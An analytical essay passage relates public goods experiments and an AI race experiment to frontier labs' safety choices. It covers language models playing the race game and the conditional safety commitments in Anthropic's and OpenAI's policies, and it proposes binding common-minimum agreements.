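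The argument resumed in 2024. *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that participants given extra training contributed more when playing with humans than with computers. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that 74% of the trained participants in one of the two experiments still gave a wrong answer when asked whether the contribution that earns a player most depends on what the others give. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) objected that there was no comparison group with ordinary training, and that people still gave a good deal when playing with computers. Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to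 explain cooperation, which is sensible advice but doesn't explain why so many trained participants answered the question wrong.

Researchers also disagree about why contributions decline. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared 237 published games and found that the rate of decline is consistent with people learning from their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important*, separated the effects of seeing one's own payoffs and seeing what others gave among 616 people, and found that seeing one's own payoffs mattered more. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), however, reports that simple learning can't produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

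Perhaps half of the matching in these experiments is a mistake or a reflex, and most of the rest comes from discomfort with unequal outcomes. An AI lab has lawyers and strategists whose job is to notice that matching a rival's safety effort costs money, so their advice might eliminate the mistaken or reflexive matching before the lab makes its first decision. Discomfort with unequal outcomes could persist despite good advice. However, labs would find it harder than students to learn from their payoffs, because a student sees the cost and return of a contribution within minutes, while a lab may never find out which accident its safety effort prevented.

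### Restarts and sorting

In 1988 Andreoni found that contributions recover when a group finishes its rounds and then starts again. Fischbacher and Gächter cite this as evidence that learning alone does not explain the decline, since people who had learned that free riding pays should not forget it during a short break. The abstract of a more recent talk, *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas*, disputes this and attributes the recovery to self-interest mixed with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

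Whatever the cause, a restart raises contributions but doesn't stop them from declining again. A new generation of models or a summit might give labs such a restart. In the example with three matchers and a free rider, restarting every third round would raise each matcher's average contribution over nine rounds from 6.5 units to 14.1. That estimate is high because it assumes that the matchers return to 20 units every time, however often the free rider has disappointed them.

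Sorting people by type addresses the cause of the decline more directly, because full matchers who play only with each other have no reason to cut back. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, cite research in which people who could choose their partners formed cooperative clusters and left free riders outside. In their own experiment, 2,591 villagers in Honduras played ten rounds in fixed, anonymous groups of five, for stakes that were large relative to local incomes. Contributions soon split into a high path and a low one, and rarely converged afterwards. The early mix mattered a lot even though players could not choose their partners. Groups in which about 60% of members gave more than the norm early on were very likely to finish high. Groups fell from the high path to the low one more often than they rose from low to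 high.

Labs can't sort themselves in quite this way, because a free rider outside the cluster still benefits from everyone else's safety effort. But three labs could agree to compare themselves only with one another. Each would then earn 24 by giving everything, compared with 20 if nobody gave. Two labs would earn only 16 each, so a cluster in the four-lab game needs at least three members for them to be better off than if nobody gave.

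### Does a unilateral example work?

In theory, selfish rivals do not respond to a lab that sets an example in a single round. The strategy method shows what real followers might do, because the player whose table counts is in effect responding to three people who have already moved. These players do respond, but not by enough.

The leading lab breaks even if its three rivals together give 1.5 more units for every unit it gives, or half a unit each. Suppose it gives 20 every round and the rivals follow the average rule from Zurich. The rivals settle at about 5.3 units each, which leaves the leader with 14.3 and each rival with 29.1. If the leader gave nothing, the rivals would settle at 1.3 each and the leader would have 21.6.

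Leading by example raises the group's total safety effort from 4 units to about 36, of which 20 are the leader's own. However, the leader loses about 7 units a round for as long as it continues. A lab that cares enough about safety might accept this loss, but each round also leaves it further behind the rivals it hopes to influence.

If rivals respond to the average of what the other labs give, leading pays once they add more than 0.75 units for each extra unit in that average. The Zurich rule, at 0.425, is well below that. In Honduras, Papamichalis and colleagues estimate that villagers' giving moved almost one for one with what their group had given in the previous round, which would be enough. The Honduran groups stayed together for all ten rounds, while the Zurich tables came from a game that people played once. Frontier labs also face the same few rivals repeatedly, which makes the Honduran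 figure somewhat more encouraging. But that figure measures how people respond to their whole group, of which a lone leader is only one part.

The effect of leading by example also depends on whose contributions followers match. Suppose one of the three rivals is a free rider and the other two are full matchers. If the two match the average, they settle at 10 units each and the leader gets 16, less than it would have if nobody gave anything. If they match the leader, they give 20 each and the leader gets 24. A lab that wants to lead by example should therefore try to make its own conduct the standard for its rivals, because when labs match the industry average, one free rider reduces what the others contribute.

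Free riders exploit any leader, but hump-shaped players do so only when the others' average contribution exceeds about half of what they could give. If one lab gives 20 and the rest give nothing, that average is only 6.7, so a hump-shaped rival would follow the leader at first and start cutting back once several labs had become generous.

Cooperation may survive even this kind of exploitation. Otsubo and colleagues simulated populations in which the more successful strategies spread, and found that hump-shaped players and unconditional contributors can coexist and together keep free riders out. This works best when the shared benefit appears only once contributions pass a threshold. One unconditional contributor is then enough to push a group of hump-shaped players over the threshold, and its share of the benefit makes up for what it contributed. However, the hump-shaped strategy did best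 in groups of about seven to thirteen. In simulated groups of four, ordinary conditional cooperators took over.

A leader's example also has less effect when rivals expect each other to ignore it. In the Zurich calculation, each rival gives 3.8 units instead of 5.3 if it thinks the other two will ignore the leader. A public example may help, since each rival then knows that the others have seen it too. The Zurich students gave more in the early rounds than their own tables predicted, and Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some were trying to raise everyone's expectations. The extra giving faded in later rounds.

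The events of autumn 2026 loosely fit this pattern. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to take in evaluators, and Anthropic followed OpenAI in publishing a loss curve, but both steps were fairly easy to match. It is harder to tell whether the more demanding steps were responses to each other, because Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's pause became public on the same day, and both companies were under pressure from the same incidents and politicians.

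A unilateral example gets followers to contribute something only because they aren't purely selfish. But real followers only partially match what others contribute, and they doubt that others will contribute, so the example doesn't reliably sustain cooperation unless the leader is prepared to keep contributing anyway. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that voluntary cooperation needs support from punishment, communication or some other institution. A lab that can't count on any of these could at least make its own contribution depend on what its rivals do.

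## An experiment on the AI race itself

Public goods experiments have no prize for being first. A student who contributes less than the others ends up with more money, but doesn't eliminate them from a contest. An AI lab that falls behind may lose customers, researchers and investors to the leader, so it has a reason to match a rival's shortcuts even if it doesn't care about fairness. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into such a race and recorded when they took shortcuts.

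### The rules and what they reward

The two researchers recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant ran a company in a technological race, which the instructions described without mentioning AI. In every round, both companies chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each round also paid points:

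| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Company plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The company that was furthest ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies got 50 each. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last.

Unsafe play could also cause a setback that wiped out all of a company's points. The risk was the share of rounds in which the company had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% maximum, for example, a company that played Unsafe in a third of its rounds had a 20% risk. Only the winner, or both companies in a tie, faced this risk, so a loser kept its points no matter how often it had played Unsafe.

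In a single round, Unsafe always pays more, just as contributing nothing does in the four-lab game. Over a whole race it depends on the risk. These are the points that a company can expect if both companies stick to one kind of play throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
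| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, each company does better by choosing Unsafe whatever its rival does, and the two do slightly better if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, the race resembles a stag hunt, in which each company does best by matching its rival's choice.

But companies can also mix Safe and Unsafe moves. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the prize by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, that move carries a risk of only 10% and brings the company about 99 points, while its rival gets 8.6. A company that sets a good example therefore loses much more here than in the four-lab game, where a lone leader loses about a third of what it would otherwise have had.

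### What the theory predicted

The experiment tests a family of models that Han developed with other colleagues, in which companies copy whatever has been working. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows where the 33% and 78% thresholds in the earlier discussion of race models come from.

Suppose that the prize *B* dwarfs all other earnings, and that Unsafe work is *s* times as fast but ends in disaster with probability *p*. Two Safe companies get *B*/2 each. Two Unsafe companies also split the prize if they avoid disaster, and they get it *s* times as quickly, so per unit of time each earns *s*(1 − *p*) times as much as a Safe company would. Safe play is better for both when

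*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

which is 33% when *s* = 1.5. Now take a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe. If it plays Safe, it gets *B*/2 against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. If it plays Unsafe, it gets *s*(1 − *p*)*B* or half of that. Safe play comes out ahead only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

which is 78%.

The 60% condition falls between these thresholds, where companies come to play Unsafe, and the 90% condition lies above both. The experiment's races end at random instead of at a finish line, which changes the thresholds, but the same comparison with the experiment's payoffs still puts the switch between the two conditions, at about 66%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han therefore preregistered the hypothesis that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also preregistered the hypothesis that people's general appetite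 for risk would affect how often they played Unsafe.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) note in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that, in theory, the zone in which companies choose safety voluntarily disappears as the number of racers grows. If we extend the calculation above to four labs, and a lab thinks that zero, one, two or three Unsafe rivals are equally likely, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 92%. With four labs, a Safe lab gets a share of the prize only if all three rivals are also Safe.

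### What the participants did

The results supported neither hypothesis. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe an average of 56% of the time after the first round, whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. The experiment was too small to rule out a slight difference, but the theory had predicted a very large one. Participants' appetite for risk, measured by their choice among six coin-flip gambles, didn't predict Unsafe choices either.

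The researchers added the 10% condition later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as the model predicted. Unsafe play was more common in that condition, at 64%. This is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the researchers ran the conditions at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% condition but only 23% in the 60% condition. The difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant in a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and risk preference and accounts for the link between paired players.

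The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after the preregistered hypotheses had failed. The clearest is that participants were more likely to play Unsafe when their rival had just done so. For participants who had just played Safe themselves, the coefficient on the rival's last move in the fullest regression is 0.607, so an Unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of Unsafe play by about 1.8. If such a participant would play Unsafe 50% of the time after a Safe move by the rival, they would do so about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one. For participants who had just played Unsafe, the same 50% would rise to about 73%, though the extra increase is only marginally significant.

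The size of this effect depends a lot on the method. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient drops to 0.28 (p = 0.057), enough to raise a participant's chance of playing Unsafe from 50% to 57%. Part of the apparent reaction to the rival's last move may therefore be that some pairs settled into Unsafe play and others didn't.

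It's also unclear why people matched their rivals. A purely selfish participant whose rival has just gained half a step has good reason to speed up, since there are later rounds to play and a prize still to win. This may not matter much to a lab trying to predict its rivals, because one company's shortcut is more likely to prompt another's whether or not the motive is selfish.

Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it in later rounds, but the effect was only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

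### Does falling behind make people reckless?

According to the paper's title, falling behind drives unsafe development. The regression supports this only under some conditions, because the effect of a lead depends on the player's own last move. The coefficients imply the following effects of being one step further ahead, which is the lead a company builds by playing Unsafe twice while its rival plays Safe:

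| Moves in the previous round | Odds of playing Unsafe change by |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

After both players chose Safe, a participant who was ahead tended to stay Safe and one who was behind tended to switch to Unsafe. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the regression leaves out first-round choices. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, leaders were if anything more likely to play Unsafe again. There is stronger evidence that the effect of being ahead depends on the player's own last move (p = 0.011).

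One explanation is that Unsafe moves are faster, so participants who like to play Unsafe are more likely to be in front. Someone who is ahead and has just played Unsafe is probably one of them, while someone who is ahead and has just played Safe may be protecting a lead. When the regression doesn't account for these differences, leaders play Unsafe slightly more often than laggards, not less, although this could be due to chance.

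A later analysis, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that catching up was not the main pattern. It sorted the participants into four rough types. About half were aggressive starters who reciprocated, 39% were cautious starters, and only 5.6% belonged to the type that played Unsafe to catch up. The boundaries between these types are blurry, and the analysis isn't an independent check because Fernández Domingos and Han are among its co-authors.

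### A model that fits only with a lot of noise

Fernández Domingos and Han built a new evolutionary model to explain the behavior they had observed. Two of its four strategies are fixed, Always Safe and Always Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move after an opening move of their own. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe, and "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" opens with Unsafe. Earlier models in this family had mostly left out the last strategy, but the researchers added it because many participants opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival.

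Members of a simulated population compare their average earnings with someone else's. If the other strategy earns *d* points more, they adopt it with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β*d*))

where β is the strength of selection. Now and then they also switch to a random strategy. With strong selection (β = 2), a single strategy takes over at each risk level. Pham and colleagues report how much Unsafe play this version predicts, which we can set beside what people did:

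| Maximum risk | Winning strategy | Unsafe play, model | Unsafe play, participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always Unsafe | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| 60% | Start Unsafe, then copy | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| 90% | Start Safe, then copy | 1.9% | 56.4% |

The predictions swing from one extreme to the other because two players who copy each other and open with the same move, Safe or Unsafe, repeat it forever.

Starting Safe does best at 90% because of how it fares against an Unsafe rival. A company that starts Safe and then copies its rival stays half a step behind for the rest of the race. It loses the prize but avoids the risk of a setback, and collects about 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 if it had been Unsafe from the beginning. Losing on purpose works under this game's rules, but coming second would protect few real AI labs from a catastrophe.

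The model comes close to the participants' behaviour only when β falls to 0.01 and one switch in twenty is random. Strong selection (a high β) would make everyone at a given risk level play alike, but participants varied widely at every level. At β = 2, a strategy that earns 30 points more than another (half the value of a fully Safe race) would almost certainly be adopted, while at β = 0.01 it is adopted only 57% of the time.

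I'd be careful about reading much into this fit.

If β were zero, the four strategies would be equally common and the rate of Unsafe play would be exactly 50%, which is already close to the participants' rate. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing the data. Because the strategies respond only to the rival's last move, the model can't show whether falling behind matters.

The weak selection that best fits the experiment is a problem for the other predictions of this family of models. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues let companies promise each other to play Safe, with penalties only for those that promise and then cheat. In their simulations, this promotes safety where it is needed. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find less Unsafe play when a few companies have many more competitors than the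 rest. That result has little bearing on a handful of frontier labs that all compete with one another. Both models assume much stronger selection, relative to the payoffs at stake, than the experiment's best fit, so real companies might move towards the safer strategies more slowly than the simulated ones, or not at all.

### How far the experiment reaches

The biggest difference between this race and the real one is that the risk was private. An Unsafe company endangered only its own points, while an accident at an AI lab could hurt its rivals and everyone else. Sharing the danger might make people more careful, because they would be endangering others, or less careful, because they would bear only part of the harm. In Han and colleagues' model, sharing a setback among the racers doesn't change the results, but the experiment didn't test this. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de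 Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows that payoff-maximising firms may race even when they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

The games were also short, at 9.6 rounds on average, which left little time to rebuild trust after an Unsafe move. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits and warn that their regressions don't establish causation. A rival's last move is partly a response to the participant's own earlier moves, so it can correlate with the participant's next move without causing it. Pairing participants with a computer that plays Safe or Unsafe at random would remove this dependence on their earlier moves.

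The participants were 28 years old on average, were not executives, and competed for a prize worth £2, so the experiment doesn't show whether lab leaders would act similarly. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency, monitoring and credible commitments to stop Unsafe play from spreading. Their findings make these measures reasonable to try, but the experiment didn't include any of them.

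### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race and compared their first five rounds with the human participants' first five. People played Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. The researchers identified eleven patterns of play. The human participants covered all of them, while most models stuck to a narrow set.

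GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 54% of the time, almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move accounted for only 7% of the weight in a statistical model predicting its choices, compared with 48% for people. Claude Opus 5 came closer to the sharp switch that the theory predicts, playing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk.

Two of the models also raced in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither played it steadily more often as competitors were added. But the round payoffs also changed with group size, so this is a poor test of the prediction that more labs mean less safety.

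Some such players probably don't understand the race. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and Mistral Large behaved differently from each other when they played developers, regulators and users, and that both were less trusting than game theory predicts.

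Instructions can also outweigh every other influence on a model's choices. When Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they played was either very cautious or very fond of risk, the share of Unsafe choices differed between the two by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human participants, actual appetite for risk made almost no difference.

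## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

A lab that sets an example on safety bears the burden even if no rival follows. It can avoid this by making a conditional commitment, announcing in advance what it will do depending on what its rivals do.

Labs have published different kinds of commitments that depend on what rivals do. A lab can promise to slow down if its rivals slow down too. It can reserve the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without any. Or it can promise to stop competing and help a rival that is about to win.

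### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic used to make its main promise unconditionally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, effective from 14 May 2025, repeated the company's 2023 commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call the change the policy's most significant update yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

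The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic argues there that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admits that this has not happened yet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and an appendix links the two with three commitments:

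- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will "meet or exceed" their overall level of protection, and will delay until it does.
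- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress.

The second commitment amounts to slowing down if rivals do. It applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. If Anthropic is level with one careful rival and one careless one, neither commitment to delay applies. The commitment to delay when in the lead is also limited, because each month of delay reduces the lead it depends on. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but that is a statement of intent rather than a commitment.

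OpenAI's best-known conditional clause works in the opposite direction, allowing the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area where another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. Under the clause, which is in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as one of the changes in that version, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it at the time. By August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach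 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A reasonable argument for such a clause is that OpenAI's filters prevent less harm once anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unprotected model. This argument depends on a lab's safety effort doing less good when its rivals are careless. In the four-lab game, a unit of safety effort returns 0.4 to each lab no matter how little the others contribute, so a careless rival gives the other labs no safety reason to cut back.

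The promise to stop competing is much older. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If the leading lab believed this promise, it could take its time over safety without fear of OpenAI overtaking it.

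The clause would be hard to rely on. OpenAI would have to decide that a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was about to win, even though reaching those conclusions would mean giving up the race. It would also have to keep the promise near the end of the race, when it would have little future cooperation left to protect. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause more mildly, as a commitment to help others advance safety rather than race them late in development. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside in this way, because its new statement of principles omits the promise. The Charter was still on the company's website in June, so it is unclear whether OpenAI considers itself committed.

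### Binding everyone to the lowest offer

None of these clauses binds anyone else. Suppose instead that the four labs sign an enforceable agreement. Each names the number of units it is willing to give, and the agreement commits all four to the lowest number named. If that number is *m*, each lab's payoff is

20 − *m* + 0.4 × 4*m* = 20 + 0.6*m*

In the ordinary game, a lab that gives one more unit gets back 0.4. Under the agreement, the lab with the lowest offer knows that raising it by one unit makes all four labs give one more. It still gives only one more unit itself, but gets back 1.6. A lab whose offer is already above the lowest can raise it further without giving more, because no lab has to give more than the lowest offer.

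Offering all 20 units is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any other offer and sometimes better. For example, if a lab's rivals offer 20, 20 and 12, offering 20 commits everyone to 12 and earns the lab 27.2, while offering 5 would earn it 23. If all four labs offer 20, each earns 32.

This differs from an exchange of conditional promises. If each lab promises to give 20 units once the other three have done so, all four can give nothing forever without breaking their word. The agreement avoids this stalemate because contributions depend on offers, and a lab that makes an offer gives nothing until the others have made theirs.

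A waiting period would suit this rule well. If four labs said they were willing to wait 90, 60, 30 and 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, all four would wait 14. The common capability limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November also apply one standard to every lab. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the leaders want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. But a capability limit affects leading and lagging labs differently, so naming one number might not settle what each lab gives up.

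### Experiments on common commitments

Economists developed this idea for climate negotiations. At Kyoto, countries tried to agree on a separate emissions cap for each country, and at Paris each country announced its own target. Some economists have proposed negotiating a single minimum carbon price instead. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared the three approaches in a laboratory experiment in Munich with 500 participants.

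Groups of four played a public goods game much like the four-lab game, except that in the main version the players had different endowments and benefited to different degrees. Each player first decided whether to join the negotiations. Those who joined spent three minutes posting proposals that everyone could see, then made their commitments, and finally all four players invested. Under the Paris design, each player committed to their own contribution. Under the Kyoto design, players had to agree unanimously on how much each of them would contribute. The third design committed everyone in the negotiations to the lowest minimum that any of them proposed. Players did this five times, with new partners each time.

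The table shows how much the players invested, as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| What the players negotiated | Binding agreements | Non-binding agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's own contribution (Paris) | 45% | 34% |
| A list of contributions (Kyoto) | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

The Kyoto design did badly because only 43% of its negotiations ended in agreement. When players agreed, they committed to 87% of the best level. Under the Paris design, players always reached a result, but participants committed to only 48% of the best level. With a common minimum, participants committed to 89%, and to 96% when all four players had joined.

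The right-hand column is more surprising. Selfish players should invest nothing when they can break an agreement without penalty, yet players who had negotiated a non-binding common minimum invested more than those who had made binding commitments under the other two designs. They still invested much less than they had promised. Across all players, including those who had stayed out of the agreement, non-binding commitments averaged 78% of the best level and investment averaged 52%.

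The advantage was smaller when Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players the same endowments and benefits, as in the four-lab game. With binding agreements, investment was then 57% under the common minimum, 58% under the Kyoto design and 41% under the Paris design. An equal split is the obvious deal for identical players, so they don't need a rule to find it. The main experiment is a better guide to real labs, which differ a lot in size and in what they stand to lose. But the 57% investment under the common minimum shows that even a binding rule can leave much of the gain unrealized.

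*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* later tested the question with participants playing diplomats. It points out that the Munich players never interacted in person and that their instructions never mentioned climate change. Schmidt and Ockenfels themselves caution that changing how parties negotiate won't automatically produce more cooperation outside the laboratory, and that the number of parties may matter.

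### Does a binding minimum survive?

Wrong beliefs about rivals do little damage when the lowest offer binds every signatory. A lab may need to be fairly sure that its rivals are willing to cooperate under grim trigger, but not under this rule, because no other signatory can give less than it does. At worst, someone offers zero and every lab keeps its 20 units.

Pessimism can still cause some trouble because the dominance is only weak. A lab that is certain another lab will offer zero gains nothing by offering more, and might not bother if a serious offer takes effort or annoys its investors. If all four labs think this way, they all offer zero and their expectations prove correct. The high offers in Munich suggest that people are rarely this pessimistic.

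Mistakes matter more, since one low offer affects everybody. Suppose each of the four labs means to offer 20 but offers 10 by mistake one time in ten. All four offers are correct about 66% of the time, and the binding minimum averages 16.6 units. With ten labs making the same mistakes, it would average 13.5. The loss is still far smaller than the loss from a mistake under grim trigger, because the labs can make new offers in the next round. They could also revise their offers before the agreement takes effect, as the Munich players did.

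The rule works well even when executives are competitive. An executive who mainly wants to stay ahead has no reason to resist it, because relative positions don't change when all signatories give the same amount. The rule also stops partial matchers from giving slightly less than the others. A minimum could in principle lead generous labs to give less than they otherwise would. Schmidt and Ockenfels cite mixed evidence on this from earlier experiments, and players in their own experiment invested more on average than they had committed to.

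### Promises without enforcement

Nothing binds frontier labs to a common minimum today. They publish policies that they can rewrite, as Anthropic did in February. People who rely on such promises have to do much more than they would under a binding minimum.

One problem is that some lab has to go first. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) describes AI executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. If each lab's promise takes effect only after the others have acted, they can all keep waiting indefinitely. Starting small reduces the risk of going first. A lab that starts with 20 units loses 12 if nobody follows, while a lab that starts with one unit loses 0.6 and can stop there.

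Labs also need to agree on what counts as a rival slowing down. In August, OpenAI paused some of its model work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had said days earlier that it didn't need to slow down because its safeguards were strong enough. Suppose Anthropic had promised to slow down whenever OpenAI did. Anthropic could have argued that the pause didn't count because OpenAI was fixing a problem with its own model, and OpenAI could have disagreed just as sincerely.

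The wording of the existing clauses could easily lead to such disputes. Anthropic will act on "strong evidence" about its competitors and match them as far as it can tell from its "best efforts" to assess them. It concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether a commitment applies. Embedded evaluators could help if labs let them publish enough for rivals to judge this.

A clause that permits relaxation is riskier, because a misreading can lower everyone's safety effort. Suppose all four labs give 20 units and have clauses like OpenAI's. Three of them wrongly conclude from the fourth lab's latest release that its safeguards are worth only 5 units. Each cuts its effort to 6, which is still more than it thinks the fourth lab is giving. The fourth lab then correctly observes that its rivals are down to 6 and cuts its effort to 7. Total effort has fallen from 80 units to 25. The three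 labs now earn 24 each and the fourth earns 23, down from 32 each.

OpenAI's conditions would make this less likely. Rigorous confirmation might catch the error, and a public announcement would give the fourth lab a chance to correct it. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer offers less protection than it seems to, since every lab in the example meets it at each step. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards if the confirmation turns out to be wrong. In its 2019 post, OpenAI warned of spirals in which one party loses trust and stops cooperating, and others then stop too.

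Anthropic's commitment to match a competitor's better protections has the safer design, because if Anthropic overestimates what a rival is doing, it wastes some effort on safety. But this commitment is also the weakest of the company's three, since it doesn't require any delay.

### Reluctant labs and outsiders

Binding everyone to the lowest offer lets the least willing lab determine the result. If three labs offer 20 and the fourth offers 2, all four give 2 and each earns 21.2. A lab can make a low offer without being confused or malicious. If the fourth lab got back only 0.2 per unit contributed instead of 0.4, it would receive just 0.8 when every lab gave one unit, which is less than it gave, so its best offer would be zero.

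Schmidt and Ockenfels acknowledge this problem for a climate agreement among nearly 200 countries, some of which don't want an ambitious policy. They favour William Nordhaus's proposal to start with a "climate club" of major economies and draw others in later with border taxes and financial support. The willing labs could likewise go ahead without the reluctant one. Signing covers only those who sign, however, and outsiders still enjoy the benefits:

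| Labs that sign and give 20 | Each signatory earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| four | 32 | – |
| three | 24 | 44 |
| two | 16 | 36 |

Three willing labs earn 24 each without the fourth. If they include it, each of the three earns 20 + 0.6*m*, where *m* is the fourth lab's offer, so they do better to leave it out if it offers less than about 6.7 units. Two labs can't benefit from an agreement on their own, and would offer nothing.

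The same table shows why a willing lab might stay out. If it expects the other three to sign whatever it does, it earns 44 by refusing and 32 by joining. In Munich, 82% of players still joined the negotiations over a common minimum, about as many as under the Paris design. If each of four labs joined independently with that probability, at least three would join about 85% of the time.

The labs could remove the temptation to stay out by agreeing that nothing takes effect until all four have signed. A lab that refused would then get 20 instead of 44, so it would have a good reason to join. But this hands a veto back to the reluctant lab, and the threat to drop the agreement may not be believable, because once one lab has refused, the other three would still rather go ahead and get 24 than give up and get 20. It also does nothing about developers who were never part of the negotiations, such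 as those in China.

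## Misjudging what rivals believe

A lab that has signed a binding safety minimum loses very little even if it badly misjudges its rivals. Frontier labs have not signed one, so each has to guess whether the others will slow down.

A lab can be wrong about a rival's actions, for instance if it thinks the rival skipped a round of tests that the rival ran. It can be wrong about a rival's intentions, and mistake a company that would gladly slow down for one determined to win. It can also be wrong about a rival's beliefs. Anthropic might know that OpenAI would like everyone to slow down, yet keep racing because it mistakenly thinks OpenAI doesn't trust Anthropic to slow down too.

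In a single round of the four-lab game, a lab that cares only about its own payoff does best by giving nothing, whatever its rivals do, so none of these errors changes its choice. Beliefs about rivals matter when the game repeats, when safety effort has to reach a threshold, or when a lab wants to match what others do.

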